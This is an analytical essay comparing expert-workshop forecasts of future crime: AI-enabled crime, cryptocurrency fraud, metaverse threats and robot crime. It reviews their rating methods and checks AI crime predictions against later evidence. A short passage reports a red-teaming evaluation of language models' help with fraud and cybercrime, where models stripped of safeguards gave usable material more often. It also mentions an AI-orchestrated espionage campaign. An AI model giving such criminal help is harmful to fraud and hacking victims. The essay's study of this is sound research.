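Each participant in the cryptocurrency study rated the frauds separately in an anonymous phone poll, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high), and also rated how certain they were. In the AI study, a reader can't tell whether a note in the middle of the grid means that the group thought the crime moderately harmful or that nobody in the group had much idea. The cryptocurrency participants tended to be surest about the two frauds they rated most profitable and feasible, which were ransomware and "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters talk up the price of a coin and then sell their own holdings. They were less sure how profitable investment scams are.

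The scale also allowed answers that the AI study's relative scores ruled out. Participants thought most of the frauds were profitable and easier to commit than to defeat.

The poll answers were not fully independent. Participants could watch the anonymised results arrive in real time, so those who answered late may have been swayed by earlier answers. The participants had also spent the previous day working together.

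Trozze and colleagues followed written rules to search the literature and put their data online. They screened 391 records from two academic searches and kept 63 studies. They also counted the publications on each type of fraud, so they could compare the attention it got in the literature with how much it worried the experts. Ransomware and fake cryptocurrency wallets were among the experts' main concerns but got only modest attention in the literature. The AI study has no such counts, so nobody can make the same comparison for it.

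The team required each publication to offer at least anecdotal evidence of a fraud and excluded blogs and news articles, because it wanted verified frauds rather than speculation about the future. That was reasonable for cryptocurrency, where fraudsters were already active, but requiring such evidence would have removed much of the AI list.

Ransomware also provides a small test of expert opinion. Earlier academic studies had found that it was not especially profitable, but the participants disagreed with this finding. Trozze and colleagues cite later industry reports that ransomware was increasing and could be very profitable. Those reports support the participants' view, although they come from companies with a commercial interest in cryptocurrency crime.

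The biggest drawback was narrow coverage. Participants rated only five problems: fake wallets, pump-and-dump schemes, investment scams, ransomware, and malware that uses a victim's computer to produce cryptocurrency. The literature review eventually counted 47 types of fraud. Groups spent much of the first day on a planning exercise, devising a fraud and then working out how to stop one devised by another group. Caldwell and colleagues describe no similar exercise. It is good preparation for judging defeatability, but it left less time for rating.

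### Thirty metaverse crimes, rated twice

Individual rating can also be used with a long list. For a study of metaverse crime published in *Futures* in 2024, Gómez-Quintero and colleagues had experts rate 30 threats. They took several definitions almost word for word from the AI study, including the question about equipping every computer user with a biometric scanner, but did not cite it. They replaced profit with frequency, meaning how often the crime was likely to happen.

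| | AI | Cryptocurrency | Metaverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop date | February 2019 | June 2019 | September and November 2022 |
| Participants | 31 | 27 | 27, then 31 |
| Crimes with published ratings | 18 | 5 | 30 |
| Source of each rating | Group of 4 to 6 | Individual | Individual |
| Scale | Grid, −3 to +3 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 10 |
| Rating of certainty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Combined score | Smaller of two sums | None | Harm × frequency |
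| High defeatability | Hard to stop | Apparently easy to stop | Easy to stop |

The last row is a trap for anyone comparing the studies.

The metaverse experts had to rate 30 threats on four dimensions and give a confidence rating for each answer, which comes to 240 answers per person. The first group had 70 minutes, or about 17 seconds an answer. They had discussed possible crimes the day before, but they can't have thought for long about each answer, whereas the AI delegates had time to argue over every crime.

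Gómez-Quintero and colleagues gave more weight to confident answers. They multiplied each rating by the person's confidence, added the products, and divided by the total confidence. Suppose three people rate a crime's harm at 9, 8 and 2, with confidence of 9, 8 and 1. The ordinary average is 6.3, but the weighted average is (81 + 64 + 2)/18 = 8.2. Weighting helps only if confident people are more often right, which earlier research had questioned. The team also calculated unweighted ratings and found that the weighting had not distorted the results.

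Individual answers show who disagreed and by how much. The first group narrowly missed the team's threshold for consensus on how achievable child grooming would be. Two people gave it the lowest possible rating, and one of them also reported no confidence in the answer. Without that person, the group would have reached consensus. In the AI study, each group produced a single note, which did not show this kind of individual disagreement.

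The second workshop, a more important addition, repeated the exercise with 31 people, 28 of them police officers from 16 countries. The first group had been mostly European and had included people from industry, academia and charities. The two groups' risk scores had a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. This is encouraging, but some agreement was to be expected because the second group heard shortened versions of the same presentations and started from the first group's list. Both groups could also be wrong, even though they agreed.

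Asking about frequency changed how the experts treated crimes with a single victim. The AI delegates had rated stalking low for harm, but the first group gave it 7.8 out of 10 for harm and 6.1 for frequency. Stalking ranked ninth of 30 for overall risk in the first group and twelfth in the second. The scenarios and the people were different, with four of the first group coming from the voluntary sector. Still, separating the damage per case from the number of cases removes an ambiguity in the AI study's definition of harm.

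The new formula is also biased, because multiplying by frequency pushes rare disasters down the list. The first group rated attacks on physical infrastructure at 8.4 for harm but 3.4 for frequency, which put them 24th, a ranking that an official responsible for power stations might object to.

### Robots, and a search for mechanisms

The Dawes Centre planned another sandpit, on crimes involving social robots, for 2–3 December 2024. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, invited its members. The organisers wanted to combine a literature review with expert opinion, as before, and to include people from civil society. They aimed to catalogue countermeasures as well as crimes.

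Hammocks and colleagues take a different approach in their paper of October 2026. They do not rank crimes or mention the AI study. They ask how opportunities for crime change, and propose four mechanisms adapted from the ways in which new species evolve:

- **Space-driven:** different places offer different opportunities. Burglars in Florida have approached riverside homes by boat, while in British suburbs they have climbed over fences with the help of wheelie bins.
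- **Utility-motivated:** offenders find an easier, safer or more rewarding method in the same setting, often because of a new tool. The move from mass phishing emails to messages aimed at particular victims is an example.
- **Pressure-driven:** a security measure, law or shock pushes offenders elsewhere. Chip and PIN made stolen cards harder to use in shops, so fraud moved towards online purchases.
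- **Attraction-led:** offenders move into a neighbouring setting by choice, as drug dealers did when they began selling through online markets.

The method used for a single crime can change several times as technology changes. Electronic immobilisers made cars harder to steal directly, so British thieves started fishing for keys through letterboxes. Keyless entry then gave them an easier method. The AI study's burglar bots, which would fetch keys through the letterbox, now look a little dated, at least for stealing cars. The delegates rated the bots as a gadget, and the study's method had no step for asking what thieves would do when cars changed.

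Hammocks and colleagues propose tracking such changes through the *modus operandi*, or how an offender commits a crime. The UK's recording standard already requires police to include it in crime reports. A new method would count as an early warning only if it persisted and spread.

Analysts could check this kind of warning against later records, which is hard to do with a position on a grid. But police can record only what has already happened and come to their attention. How a crime was committed is also often described only in free text, and analysts would need software to extract it at scale. Hammocks and colleagues see crime records as a guide to trends that have already begun, and expert workshops as better suited to opportunities for crime further ahead. The AI workshop looked further ahead, so police records could complement such a workshop but not replace it.

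### Why events are only a partial test

The AI study covered up to 15 years ahead, to early 2034, and only a little over half of that time had passed by December 2026. The delegates also placed crimes in columns on a grid without giving probabilities or dates, so their ratings can't be scored for accuracy. Scoring would require many forecasts such as a 30% chance that a crime would happen by 2025.

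Even good crime figures would test only some of the ratings. A crime that happens often must be achievable and is probably profitable or hard to stop. But the number of cases doesn't show whether the delegates judged the crime's harm correctly.

Bowers and Johnson expect that there will rarely be "hard data" on new technologies and crime, and suggest using expert opinion. The same shortage makes it difficult to check the experts' judgements afterwards. Maras writes in *AI crime*, an article published in January 2026 by the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, that nobody really knows how common AI crime is. Countries have no standard categories or methods for counting it, and most available information comes from criminal cases, government press releases and news reports. Journalists are more likely to report a cloned voice than a dull phishing email, so a count based on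 the news would favour some of the same crimes that were prominent in the AI workshop.

Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, add in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) that incident reports rarely identify the AI model or describe how existing defences performed. They cite British figures showing that romance fraud takes £106 million a year and that identity fraud makes up 59% of reported fraud cases, but neither figure measures how much of the fraud involved AI. Legal categories can also hide AI's role, since an AI-generated image of child abuse and a photograph may be recorded as the same offence.

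### Impersonation and cyberattacks

The delegates ranked audio and video impersonation first. One of their examples was a criminal who poses as somebody's child on a video call to get money from an elderly parent. Maras describes a very similar fraud, in which grandparents get a distressing call that appears to come from a grandchild in trouble. Some fraud victims say they recognised the voice of a relative. Criminals have also reportedly used deepfakes to pose as homeowners and sell property that isn't theirs.

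Many of these voice cases are only suspected of involving AI. A frightened person on a bad line might mistake a human impersonator for a grandchild, and investigators may have no recording to examine. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, people can now make realistic audio, video and images with minimal effort, and criminals already use AI in impersonation scams.

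The high rating for achievability therefore looks right. The delegates' larger fear was that people would stop trusting genuine recordings. That is much harder to check, because counting frauds would not measure it.

Learning-based cyberattacks were only in the medium group. The delegates thought they would be harmful and profitable but were less certain that criminals could carry them out. Later reports suggest the delegates were too doubtful. Maras reports that criminals use AI to develop malware and find weaknesses in computer systems. Mai and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic on the "first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign". A higher rating for achievability might have moved the crime up the ranking, though its exact place also depended on the other three ratings.

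Mai and colleagues also tested how much help 14 language models gave with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime. In 88.5% of cases, the model refused or gave only generic material. This is weak evidence against the threat by late 2026, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers tested only text and made little effort to get past the safeguards. The results are more useful for judging defeatability. Two models with their safeguards removed gave ready-to-use material, or better, in 22.5% of cases, compared with 5.6% overall. Safeguards let a company block misuse without the public having to do anything, but they don't protect anyone from a criminal who uses a model without them.

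### Driverless vehicles

The use of driverless vehicles as weapons was in the top group, partly because the delegates rated such attacks as highly achievable. In October 2026, Hammocks and colleagues still treated the misuse of autonomous vehicles as a future possibility, giving ram-raiding and disrupting energy grids as examples. They write that offenders may not exploit such opportunities immediately, or ever, but that designers should try to remove them.

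Eight years without a major attack is not enough reason to call the rating a failure. Even if the danger were serious, with a 5% chance of a major attack each year, the chance of eight years without one would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

The missing date is a bigger problem for this crime than for the others. Caldwell and colleagues wrote that fully driverless cars were not yet available, and that an attacker would have to override extensive safety systems. A delegate might therefore have taken "highly achievable" to mean feasible within a few years, or feasible once the cars were common. Separate estimates for 2024, 2029 and 2034 would have shown whether the delegates disagreed.

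### The crime missing from the list

The published list has no entry for AI-made sexual abuse imagery. In 2025, police from 19 countries took part in Operation Cumberland and, Maras reports, arrested numerous people linked to an online platform for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The operation shows that the crime is real and that police take it seriously, but not how widespread it is. Criminals also use generative AI to make sexual images of adults, mostly women, without their consent.

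Gómez-Quintero and colleagues point out that experts in a 1995 forecasting study had already foreseen computer-generated abuse material. The AI workshop's briefings covered the technology for generating convincing fake images, so the state of AI in 2019 does not easily explain the missing entry. Even with its own note, the crime might have ranked low because the delegates emphasized scale.

The metaverse study shows that a literature search can miss such a crime. Its search found non-consensual sexual images, including deepfakes, but not child sexual abuse material. Experts at the first workshop added that, as paid, immersive streaming, and gave it the highest risk score of all 30 threats. This scenario differs from AI-generated images, but a list drawn only from the literature would have left out the threat they rated highest. Police officers at the second workshop suggested two new scenarios,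 though neither reached their top ten.
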